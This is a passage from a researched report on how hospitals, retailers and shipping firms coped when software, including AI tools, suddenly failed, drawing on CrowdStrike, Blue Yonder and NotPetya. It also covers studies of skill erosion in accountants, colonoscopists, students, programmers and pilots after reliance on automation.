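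Duke and Mass General Brigham failed together because they had bought the same security software, which makes this a common-mode failure. They are hundreds of miles apart and did not depend on each other. WakeMed, a hospital group close to Duke, did not use CrowdStrike and had no trouble.

The effects varied widely even among CrowdStrike's customers. Mass General Brigham cancelled all its non-urgent care for the day but kept its emergency departments open. Duke postponed about a fifth of the day's operations. One possible reason is that Duke's clinicians could open patients' records on iPhones and iPads, which don't run Windows.

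In a smaller cascade, the failure also affected some hospitals indirectly by taking down local emergency call centres, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). A hospital with a different security supplier could still have had this problem.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected less than 1% of all Windows computers. The disruption was still widespread because so many of CrowdStrike's customers run important services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) says that several American airlines grounded flights, and some banks had trouble processing transactions or letting customers into their accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* also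 reports delayed news broadcasts and 911 centres that could not function.

Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by the following Monday. Delta said its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the number of changes. The aircraft were fine, but the airline could not match them with pilots and cabin crew. The backlog resembles a metastable failure, which continues after its original cause is gone.

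The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, $5.4 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that health care companies lost about $1.9 billion of this and airlines about $860 million. The estimate is rough because it came out within five days of the outage, and it leaves out non-profit hospital groups such as Duke and Mass General Brigham.

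### Measuring the disruption from outside

A year later, a team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego published the first national measurement of the hospital disruption in JAMA Network Open. The team sent requests at regular intervals to hospital systems connected to the internet, such as appointment-booking websites, and recorded which ones stopped responding on 19 July. The study covered only hospitals that used electronic records from Epic, a large American supplier, and had a public connection for exchanging health data.

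Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The researchers counted 1,098 services that stopped responding. Of these, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and records, and 169 concerned operations such as email and staff scheduling. Another 58 supported research, and the rest were irrelevant to the hospitals' current work or impossible to classify. Many services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

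CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not checked with hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, used CrowdStrike or were really down. This is a fair criticism of the exact count, and the researchers accept that a missing response can have other causes. But it seems unlikely that hundreds of hospitals had unrelated faults on the day of a worldwide outage. Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* notes that the team also monitored the hospitals before and after the failure, which gives a basis for comparison. A hospital could also lose a service because its supplier used CrowdStrike, even if the hospital did not.

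The scan could also have missed a lot. Most of the crashed computers at Duke and Mass General Brigham were on wards and desks, where an outside scan can't reach them. The figure of 759 is best read as a rough count of hospitals with visible disruption, not an estimate of how many patients were harmed.

### What longer losses do to patients

The best evidence of harm comes from ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examines 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by 17–25%, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Patient numbers returned to normal within about three weeks.

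The researchers studied people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Hospitals send some patients elsewhere during an attack, so comparing all patients' death rates before and during it would be misleading. People already in hospital tend to be sicker than those discharged in the previous five weeks, since sick patients stay longer. To allow for this, the researchers measured the gap in death rates between the two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the corresponding gap at other hospitals in the state. The remainder should be the effect of the attack.

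That calculation gave about 8 extra deaths in hospital for every 1,000 patients already admitted. If attacks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. A second comparison, with hospitals that criminals attacked later, gave 12 extra deaths per 1,000. For the most disruptive attacks, the range was 13 to 19. The earlier draft of the study gave a relative increase of 21% or 36%. The final version gives 34–38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

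This is probably the strongest estimate available, because patients already in hospital did not choose to be there during an attack. But the draft found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the 30-day figures may vary too much to show an effect of this size. Working computers would therefore not necessarily have prevented all the extra deaths in hospital.

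Neighbouring hospitals take in most of the displaced patients. McGlave and her co-authors found no increase in deaths there on average, but studies of a single severe attack suggest that neighbours can struggle. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* compared two emergency departments before and during a month-long attack on a nearby hospital group in 2021. The median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. The study covers only two departments, and some of the change may have had other causes.

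*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of earlier research, cites a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. At hospitals next to one under cyberattack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The number of patients must have been small. One survivor among 22 people gives 4.5%, for example, and three more survivors would have raised the figure to 18%. The result is a reason to study more attacks, but it is too uncertain to treat as a typical effect.

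Less severe losses can cause little measurable harm. The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% a day. It found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, although that measure would miss patients harmed later by a delayed operation.

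In all these attacks, staff lost far more than AI, including records, scans and sometimes the machines that dispense drugs. A hospital that lost only its AI would still have all of these, so for now the effect should be much smaller.

### What AI does in hospitals

The most visible use of AI in hospitals in 2026 is note-taking. A program listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which the doctor corrects and signs. Other systems examine scans and move likely emergencies, such as a bleed in the brain, to the front of the radiologist's queue. Deterioration alerts use pulse, blood tests and other measurements to warn that a patient may be getting worse. Planning systems predict when beds will become free and how many nurses each ward will need. Doctors also ask AI models for possible diagnoses or summaries of medical research.

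A US government survey found that 71% of hospitals used AI predictions within their electronic records in 2024. Most of those hospitals got the predictions from the company that supplied their records system. A failure at one of these companies could therefore cut off both the records and the predictions at every hospital it supplies.

| Use of AI | First hour without it | First day | First month |
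|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Doctors type or dictate their notes | Clinics run late and notes pile up | Hospitals book fewer patients or hire typists |
| Sorting scans | An unexpected emergency may wait in the queue | Radiologists sort the queue by hand | Reading backlogs grow where AI had replaced some human work |
| Deterioration alerts | Staff may notice a decline later | Nurses make extra checks | Extra deaths become more likely |
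| Bed and staff planning | Staff follow the existing plan | Managers telephone wards to find beds | Planning takes more staff time and patients wait longer |
| Diagnosis support | Doctors ask colleagues or look things up | Difficult cases take longer | Doctors who had relied on it may miss more |

This ordering is mostly inference, but a few studies provide some numbers. Escobar and colleagues (2020) evaluated deterioration alerts at hospitals belonging to Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation. Specially trained nurses reviewed each alert remotely before contacting the ward. Kaiser estimated that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year. If all that benefit disappeared with the alerts, the hospitals together would have about 0.06 extra deaths in an hour, 1.4 in a day and 43 in a month. These figures are probably too high, because staff could watch patients more closely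 once they knew the alerts were gone. If they didn't know, the figures might be about right.

AI that sorts scans by urgency matters most when nobody expected an emergency, because doctors who suspect a stroke normally call for an immediate reading anyway. If a radiologist has 12 routine scans waiting and spends five minutes on each, the next scan to arrive would wait an hour without the AI, even if it showed a bleed.

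Where AI has replaced some of the radiologists who read scans, losing it would leave too few people to do the work. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI reduced radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44%. A clinic that had adjusted its staffing to match would face almost 80% more readings if it returned to the old method. A long queue would build up over the following month, though the first hour would be unaffected. Lost skill could slow the work further, since a study of colonoscopies suggests that regular use of AI can weaken doctors' own ability to spot growths.

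### When clinical AI has stopped

There are few public accounts of clinical AI failing suddenly, and there doesn't seem to be a good study of what happened to patients when it did. The nearest large case was in June 2017, when the NotPetya malware disabled the American company Nuance's transcription services, which combined speech recognition with human editing. Some hospitals waited weeks for the services to return. Doctors could type their notes or use another dictation service, but an outage like this can leave reports of earlier consultations stuck in the supplier's system.

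In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital chose to stop using Epic's AI alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the arrival of Covid patients had set off too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues (2021) later found that, before the pandemic, the tool had missed about two-thirds of the hospital's sepsis cases. Losing a tool that misses so many cases may do patients very little harm, so hospitals need to know how well their AI works before they can judge how much protection it needs.

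### Paper, read-only records and drills

Hospitals call their fallback for computer failures *downtime procedures*. Staff switch to a read-only copy of patients' records, which shows details such as allergies and current medicines. They write orders and observations on paper forms, and carry or phone test results between departments. When the computers work again, staff type in what was recorded on paper. Hospitals get some practice during planned software updates, which usually last a few hours.

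The CrowdStrike failure tested these procedures for much longer. Mass General Brigham's records were read-only until about 11 p.m. on 19 July. Paul Biddinger, who leads the group's emergency preparations, said most of its health workers had "not really worked on paper". Their paper notes often didn't match the layout of the electronic record, which made them harder to enter afterwards, so the group planned to print forms that look like its screens. A hospital should also keep its read-only copy on a few computers that don't run the same security software as the rest, so that staff can still read it if the other machines crash.

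Paper can replace a patient's record fairly well, but not an automatic alert that the patient is deteriorating. Britain's National Early Warning Score is a better substitute for the alert, and nurses can calculate it by hand. They give points for measurements such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and a total of seven or more calls for an emergency response. For bed planning, a ward could print the latest forecast every few hours, which would at least give managers a starting point.

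American guidance covers the loss of records well. Federal rules require hospitals to back up patient data and plan for emergencies. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them to prepare for four weeks or longer without vital technology. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, warns that federal agencies don't always make such plans or test them. The report did not examine private hospitals, but they may well have the same weakness.

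Hospitals have less guidance on losing AI. Sittig and Singh (2024), writing in the medical journal JAMA, recommended that hospitals prepare for the loss of AI as they do for the loss of electronic records, and make sure authorised staff can switch an AI system off at any hour. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in 2025. None of its seven main elements, which include privacy, monitoring and training, is specifically about working without the AI.

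An ordinary downtime drill does not fill this gap, because everyone can see that the computers are off. Staff could easily overlook missing alerts, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. A more useful drill would switch off the AI for one shift while the records stay on. A few nurses in another room would still receive the alerts and step in if the ward missed something serious.

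## Logistics and the Blue Yonder attack of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 ransomware disabled part of Blue Yonder, an Arizona company whose software helps retailers forecast demand, order stock, run warehouses and schedule staff. Shops stayed open and lorries could still run, but some companies no longer knew what was in their warehouses or how much to order. Blue Yonder has more than 3,000 customers and uses machine learning to model demand, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. The attack therefore came closer to the sudden loss of a cognitive layer than the Rogers or CrowdStrike failures, although it also took away ordinary stock records.

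### What stopped, and what staff did by hand

| Customer | What stopped | What staff did | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbucks | Shift scheduling and records of hours worked | Used pen and paper | Payroll working again by 26 November |
| Morrisons | Warehouse management for fresh food | Used a manual backup process | No view of stock for four days, and gaps on shelves for months |
| Sainsbury's | Functions it did not specify | Used contingency plans it did not describe | Service back by 26 November |
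| BIC, a pen maker | Some shipping | Made plans with its partners | Not reported |

Starbucks had the easiest time, although ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* reports that about 11,000 of its stores were affected. As Heinzl reported in *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack* (2024), the company decided to pay staff for their scheduled shifts, even if they had worked more or fewer hours. It could correct mistakes later. Starbucks also makes its rotas three weeks ahead, so it already had finished ones to use. Four days into the failure, it was sending managers a template for the week of 9 December.

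Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, had no such reserve for fresh food. Reuters' *UK's Morrisons says cyber attack at technology provider dented Christmas sales* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Rami Baitiéh, as saying that the loss of the warehouse system left the company "without visibility" of its fresh stock. One supplier told The Grocer that all its chilled orders for the day had been cancelled. Morrisons also warned the smaller shops it supplies that availability of some products could fall to 60%. Suppliers had food and shops had room for it, but the depots could not handle the normal flow.

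Several other Blue Yonder customers, including Asda and Waitrose, had no trouble. ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers* adds Gap and Walgreens. The ransomware had hit Blue Yonder's private cloud, where the company runs software for its customers. In a statement quoted in RH-ISAC's *Blue Yonder Software Hack Impacting UK Grocery and FMCG Stores*, Blue Yonder said that the attack had not affected its public cloud or a stock-ordering product that runs on retailers' own computers. Some retailers probably avoided disruption because they used one of these, though the retailers did not say which versions they used.

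### Why Morrisons took months to recover

For the first few days, Blue Yonder's *Customer Update* (2024) gave no date for restoring service. By 1 December "several" customers were back online, and by 12 December, three weeks after the attack, a "significant majority" were. Baitiéh told LBC (2025) that Morrisons had found a workaround quickly, but on 29 January its shelves were still not as well stocked as before the attack.

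This is probably partly because bad records outlast the failure that caused them. Morrisons (2025) reported damage to its stock accuracy, availability, waste and forecasting. If the computer lists 40 crates of lettuce and the depot has 10, the software will not order more until someone counts them. Forecasts can also go wrong, because a program that learns from sales may treat lost sales from empty shelves as a lack of demand. Staff have to correct these errors while also refilling the shops.

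The cost to Morrisons was noticeable but far from ruinous. Its like-for-like sales, which exclude the effect of opening and closing shops, grew by 4.9% in the quarter before the attack, 2.1% in the quarter that included it and 3.9% in the next. If growth would otherwise have been midway between 4.9% and 3.9%, Morrisons lost roughly £90 million of sales in a quarter worth £4 billion. The attack alone probably accounted for less than that, since Morrisons also had separate computer problems just before Christmas. Underlying earnings for the full year were £835 million, the same as the year before, according to Retail Gazette's *Morrisons records ‘resilient’ annual results as festive sales rise* (2026).

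### How Maersk moved containers without computers

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost far more on 27 June 2017, when the NotPetya malware entered its network through Ukrainian tax software. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports that the malware destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, said it infected the network within seven minutes. Maersk had no plan for losing all its computers at once.

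Maersk's ships kept running normally, but staff at its terminals could not tell which containers to unload or where to send them. Most of the affected terminals were moving cargo again within two days, but the one in Los Angeles stayed closed until 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Staff coordinated the work with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. Søren Skou, the chief executive, said in The Register's *NotPetya ransomware attack cost us $300m* (2017) that he had lost his email and address book and had to use WhatsApp too.

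After the 2017 cyberattack, Maersk took its first new bookings by hand. A day after the attack, it could also accept them through INTTRA, an outside booking platform that was still running, as Gronholt-Pedersen reported in *Maersk Booking System Back In Action after Cyber Attack* (2017). One customer service team set up its own booking system and took more than 30,000 bookings, according to Fraud Conference News' *Implementing the Lessons Learned From Maersk's Major Cyberattack*. For four weeks, port authorities let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the documents afterwards. They agreed, Banks thought, because Maersk had been open about the attack.

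These methods worked surprisingly well. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company handled 80% of its normal volume by hand during ten days without computers (quoted in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). Banks said 95% of containers reached their destinations on time. Both men had reason to praise their company's response, but its accounts give Snabe's figure some support. A 20% drop lasting ten days would reduce a quarter's volume by about 2%, and Maersk attributed a 2.5% fall in its third-quarter container volumes to the recovery, according to CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller - Mærsk A/S grows revenue and underlying profit*.

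The work that staff could not do by hand tended to depend on detailed records. Fortune (2017) reported that customers could not find out where their cargo was. The Maritime Executive noted that Maersk was refusing explosives and some other dangerous goods at Scandinavian ports, probably because staff could not check them reliably.

### The copy that survived in Lagos

To rebuild its network, Maersk needed its Active Directory, the database that identifies every employee and computer and controls who may log in to what. It had backups of other data, but the index to those backups was on an infected server. The malware had also reached the directory servers connected to the network, so keeping several copies of the directory gave no protection.

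One copy survived because a power cut in Lagos, Nigeria, had taken the server there offline. An administrator removed the server's hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected both the administrator and the drive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, Banks estimates that this saved up to four weeks. Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, says in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that the company was lucky.

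Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Without the Lagos drive, that might have taken more than five weeks. Business was back to normal after two weeks, although Banks said some systems took three months. 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM helped him. A company might struggle to hire that many if hundreds of others were rebuilding at the same time.

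Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The 2025 figure from Banks, $700 million excluding lost revenue, is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts. The lower range is safer to use because Maersk reported it to investors at the time.

### How far the losses spread

NotPetya also reduced the profits of its victims' customers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) studied the customers of eight large companies that the attack hit directly, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. It compared the change in the customers' profits with the change at similar firms that did not buy from any of the eight. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms, or at least $7.3 billion in total, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021). The eight companies themselves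 reported losses of about $1.8 billion, a quarter as much.

This is some of the best evidence of a cascade between companies, although Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect one step further on, among the customers' own customers. The losses were concentrated among firms with few alternative suppliers. Firms got through the disruption by borrowing from banks, which NotPetya had not hit. The damage might have spread further if the same attack had disabled the banks.

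Having other places to shop probably protected British shoppers in 2024 too. Someone who found no salad at Morrisons could usually buy it at another supermarket. This would have been much harder if every large supermarket had lost its planning system in the same week.

### Two days of stock and a three-day failure

Many shops hold small stocks because storage costs money and fresh food spoils. In *just-in-time* delivery, goods arrive shortly before they are needed, which leaves little time to repair a broken ordering system. The American wholesaler United Natural Foods took some systems offline after discovering an intruder on 5 June 2025. Within a week, Fortune (2025) reported shortages of some items at Whole Foods, one of the wholesaler's main customers.

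A hypothetical shop sells 100 cartons of milk a day and normally opens with 200. Each day's order arrives before the shop opens the next morning. The ordering system fails early on Monday and returns early on Thursday, so the shop misses the deliveries due on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The table also shows what would happen if staff phoned in rough orders of 60 cartons a day.

| Day | Cartons at opening, no orders | Cartons at opening, orders by phone |
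|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200 | 200 |
| Tuesday | 100 | 160 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 120 |
| Thursday | 0 | 80 |
| Sales lost | 200 | 20 |

Without the phone orders, customers notice nothing for the first two days. The shelf is then empty for two days, including Thursday, when the ordering system is working again but its first delivery has not arrived. If the depot can send at most 120 cartons a day after that, the shop does not open with its usual 200 cartons until the following Tuesday. Recovery is slow when there is little spare capacity, as in the earlier model of repair backlogs. A second failure that weekend would empty the shelf much sooner than the first did.

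A shop that normally opened with 400 cartons would lose no sales, but it would have to store the extra 200 every day of the year, and some would go sour. Although the phone orders are 40% too small, they prevent nine-tenths of the lost sales at almost no cost. For fresh food, a rough ordering method that staff can start on the first morning is probably a better investment than a bigger fridge. Larger stocks make more sense for tins, spare parts and some hospital medicines, which keep for months.

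### What AI decides in supply chains

AI now makes or shapes many of the decisions that Blue Yonder's customers had to make by hand after the attack. An Amazon model forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day, using past sales, weather and holidays. Amazon credits it with a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and 20% in regional forecasts. People could not take over this work, because forecasting 100 million products a day would take 100,000 planners if each could handle 1,000. Amazon's realistic fallback would be its earlier system, which used only past sales, if engineers keep it working.

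When one place has too much of a product and another too little, Walmart's "self-healing inventory" system automatically redirects the goods, often before a shop sees a problem, according to Walmart (2025). The company says this has saved more than $55 million, as reported in PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations*. That is small for a retailer with annual sales of roughly $680 billion, so for now Walmart could lose the system without much financial harm. By 2026 its staff were also using AI agents to find bottlenecks and to balance product range, speed and cost across the network, according to CIO Dive (2026).

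Walmart has used AI to negotiate with suppliers as well. In a 2021 trial described in *Harvard Business Review*, a chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers it approached and saved an average of 1.5%. Losing such a chatbot would rarely matter for days or weeks, because existing contracts stay in force. It would matter sooner to lose the programs that choose the order of a driver's deliveries or assign ships to berths and cranes. Drivers could follow yesterday's route and a port could take ships in order of arrival, but both would waste time, and queues could build up at a busy port within a day.

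Better forecasts also let a shop hold less of the stock that would protect it if the forecasts disappeared. Retailers hold *safety stock* in case demand is higher than expected, and a common formula makes it proportional to their forecasting errors. Supply Chain Dive reports that AI forecasts help Walmart avoid keeping excess stock in its warehouses. Suppose 100 of the milk shop's 200 cartons are safety stock, and AI cuts its forecasting errors by a fifth. The shop can then open with 180 cartons and run out no more often than before. In the same three-day failure, it would run out on Tuesday and lose 220 sales instead of 200. The extra loss is small and the shop saves money every day, so using the AI still looks sensible. The risk grows if a company keeps cutting stock as its forecasts improve and never checks how long the remaining stock would last without them.

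### Whether improvisation would still work

Maersk, Starbucks and Sainsbury's all kept serving customers, and even Morrisons' sales grew. These cases are strong evidence that a supply chain can keep running when its planning software fails. But conditions were favourable. INTTRA was running when Maersk needed another way to take bookings, customs authorities were willing to wait for documents, and people could still do the physical work without instructions from a computer.

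More than 90% of Maersk's orders already came through the internet in 2017, and Snabe expected documents to become entirely digital and ships to sail themselves. After that, he said, companies could no longer overcome such an attack with "human resilience". Ships do not yet sail themselves on any large scale, but warehouses have become more automated. By early 2026, about 60% of Walmart's stores were receiving some goods from automated warehouses, according to Quartz. An employee can find a missing pallet in an ordinary warehouse by walking the aisles, but in an automated one the pallet may be on a high rack that only a computer-controlled crane can reach.

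## What people can still do when the system is taken away

Maersk's staff could move containers without computers in 2017 partly because they still knew how the work fitted together. People who have left a task to software for years may have lost that knowledge. The best-documented example is a Finnish accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees, which in 2015 stopped using a program that had been doing one difficult part of the job.

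### An accounting firm without its software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a company it calls AccComp, which used a program to handle fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over several years, and Finnish accounts and tax returns can spread it differently. If a machine costs €100,000, and in the first year the accounts write off €10,000 and the tax return €25,000, the accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it for years. The program did this automatically and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It was probably conventional software that followed fixed rules.

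AccComp dropped the program to simplify its computer systems. The replacement had no special function for fixed assets. One accountant recalled that the people choosing the features had left it out as a "luxury feature". The accountants went back to Excel without knowing everything the old program had done, and nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. The accountants had sent in requests for the new system before the change, but they didn't ask for this step because they didn't know it existed. The errors came to light months later, when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match.

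The researchers found the case by accident in late 2016, while asking accountants about automation in general. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 interviews with 16 people. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after the change, so the evidence is mostly what a few people remembered. The accountants also wanted the program back, which gave them a reason to stress the difficulties. But outsiders found the errors, so the loss was real. The two papers differ on how long AccComp had used the program. The earlier one gives more than a decade, and the later one, which has the more detailed timeline, gives seven years.

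### Why nobody noticed, and how the staff recovered

Nobody noticed the loss of skill because the program worked so well. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," one accountant said. The tax office had often queried the accountants' reports, but it almost stopped. When it did ask something, the program usually supplied the answer, and one accountant pasted it into her reply. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked.

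AccComp took the sensible precaution of sending one specialist to outside courses and having that person teach the others. But one accountant remembered not paying attention during the lessons because the software already contained the rules, and managers never checked what anyone had learned. The company came to depend on the specialist, who left soon after the software was gone.

To recover, the accountants opened old client records in the retired program and copied its forms into Excel to work out its method. AccComp hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing entries. The firm then made training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, roughly two years after the change.

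Some things that helped during those two years might be missing after a sudden loss of AI. The old program still opened, its maker was still in business, and a senior manager still knew the subject well. People can also correct accounting mistakes later, which may not be possible in a control room. If an AI model is withdrawn, a company might lose both the model and its supplier's help, so it would need its own record of what the model did.

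### Colonoscopies in Poland

AccComp's accountants could only describe the skills they had lost, but doctors' skills are easier to measure, at least for some tasks. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of performance.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each performed more than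 2,000 colonoscopies. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this extra work might explain the fall in detection. The patients may also have differed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no recorded reason for 37% of the examinations. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly due to luck.

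The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. In an earlier trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Either the patients and working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on.

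If AI did cause the fall, it probably wasn't because the doctors forgot their skills. After the AI arrived, they still did 47% of their examinations without it, and people with decades of experience rarely forget a skill in three months of half-time practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Such a lapse of attention would be most dangerous on the first day without the AI, but an employer should be able to correct it much faster than a gap in knowledge.

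The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed. Any growths the doctors missed were therefore probably less urgent, although the study was too small to be sure.

### The Norwegian trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

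| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. A lasting loss as large as the apparent one in Poland is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

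Two explanations could plausibly reconcile the studies. One is that the AI was still in use on other days in Poland, while in Norway it was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop expecting help, which fits a lapse of attention. The other is that the experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose, because the AI had not improved their results.

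The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last periods. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues mention a similar problem with a three-year study by Okumura's group, which found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. On balance, the evidence that AI makes experienced doctors permanently worse at colonoscopy is weak.

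### Students and programmers who lose AI help

Controlled experiments have found clearer losses among people who were still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice and then set an exam without it. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

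In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a code library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant. That half finished only slightly faster, and on a quiz afterwards without AI they averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers who had asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had let it write the code.

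These experiments measure how well people learn something new in a few hours or days. They don't show whether a programmer with ten years' experience gets worse after a year of using AI, and there doesn't seem to be a good controlled study of that. Asking programmers whether their skills have declined is a poor substitute, because they can misjudge how AI affects their work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been faster. Staff who misjudge what AI adds will probably also misjudge how well they would manage without it.

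### What pilots practise

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. American rules require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including at low speed and without a reliable airspeed reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends manual flying on ordinary flights but doesn't require it.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites simulator studies in which pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls but lost some of their ability to keep track of the flight. Between 38% and 44% failed basic tasks of the second kind. The evidence on handling is mixed, because Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that fine control fades too. Still, the pattern fits Bainbridge's warning about diagnosis. Staff would not maintain their diagnostic skill through exercises in which a trainer announces the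 fault and they only carry out the repair.

Aviation also has three safeguards that many utilities lack: simulators where pilots can safely practice handling rare failures, examiners who know what good flying looks like, and a rule that pilots who fail can't carry passengers until the problem is fixed. AccComp provided the courses but didn't include an exam.

### A model in which skill collapses

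Park and colleagues also tried to predict when dependence on AI becomes very hard to reverse. Their model follows a person's skill, H, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of the work they delegate to AI, D:

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D, and they learn slowly if they know almost nothing. The part after it is forgetting, at a rate set by β. In a second equation, people delegate more whenever the AI's ability is higher than their own, and they do so faster if others are delegating too.

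The researchers simulated 100 people for 200 steps. They measured the AI's ability as a fraction of a human expert's.

| AI's ability | Average human skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise a population. Here, a small improvement in the AI makes people delegate much more. They then forget more, which makes the AI look even better.

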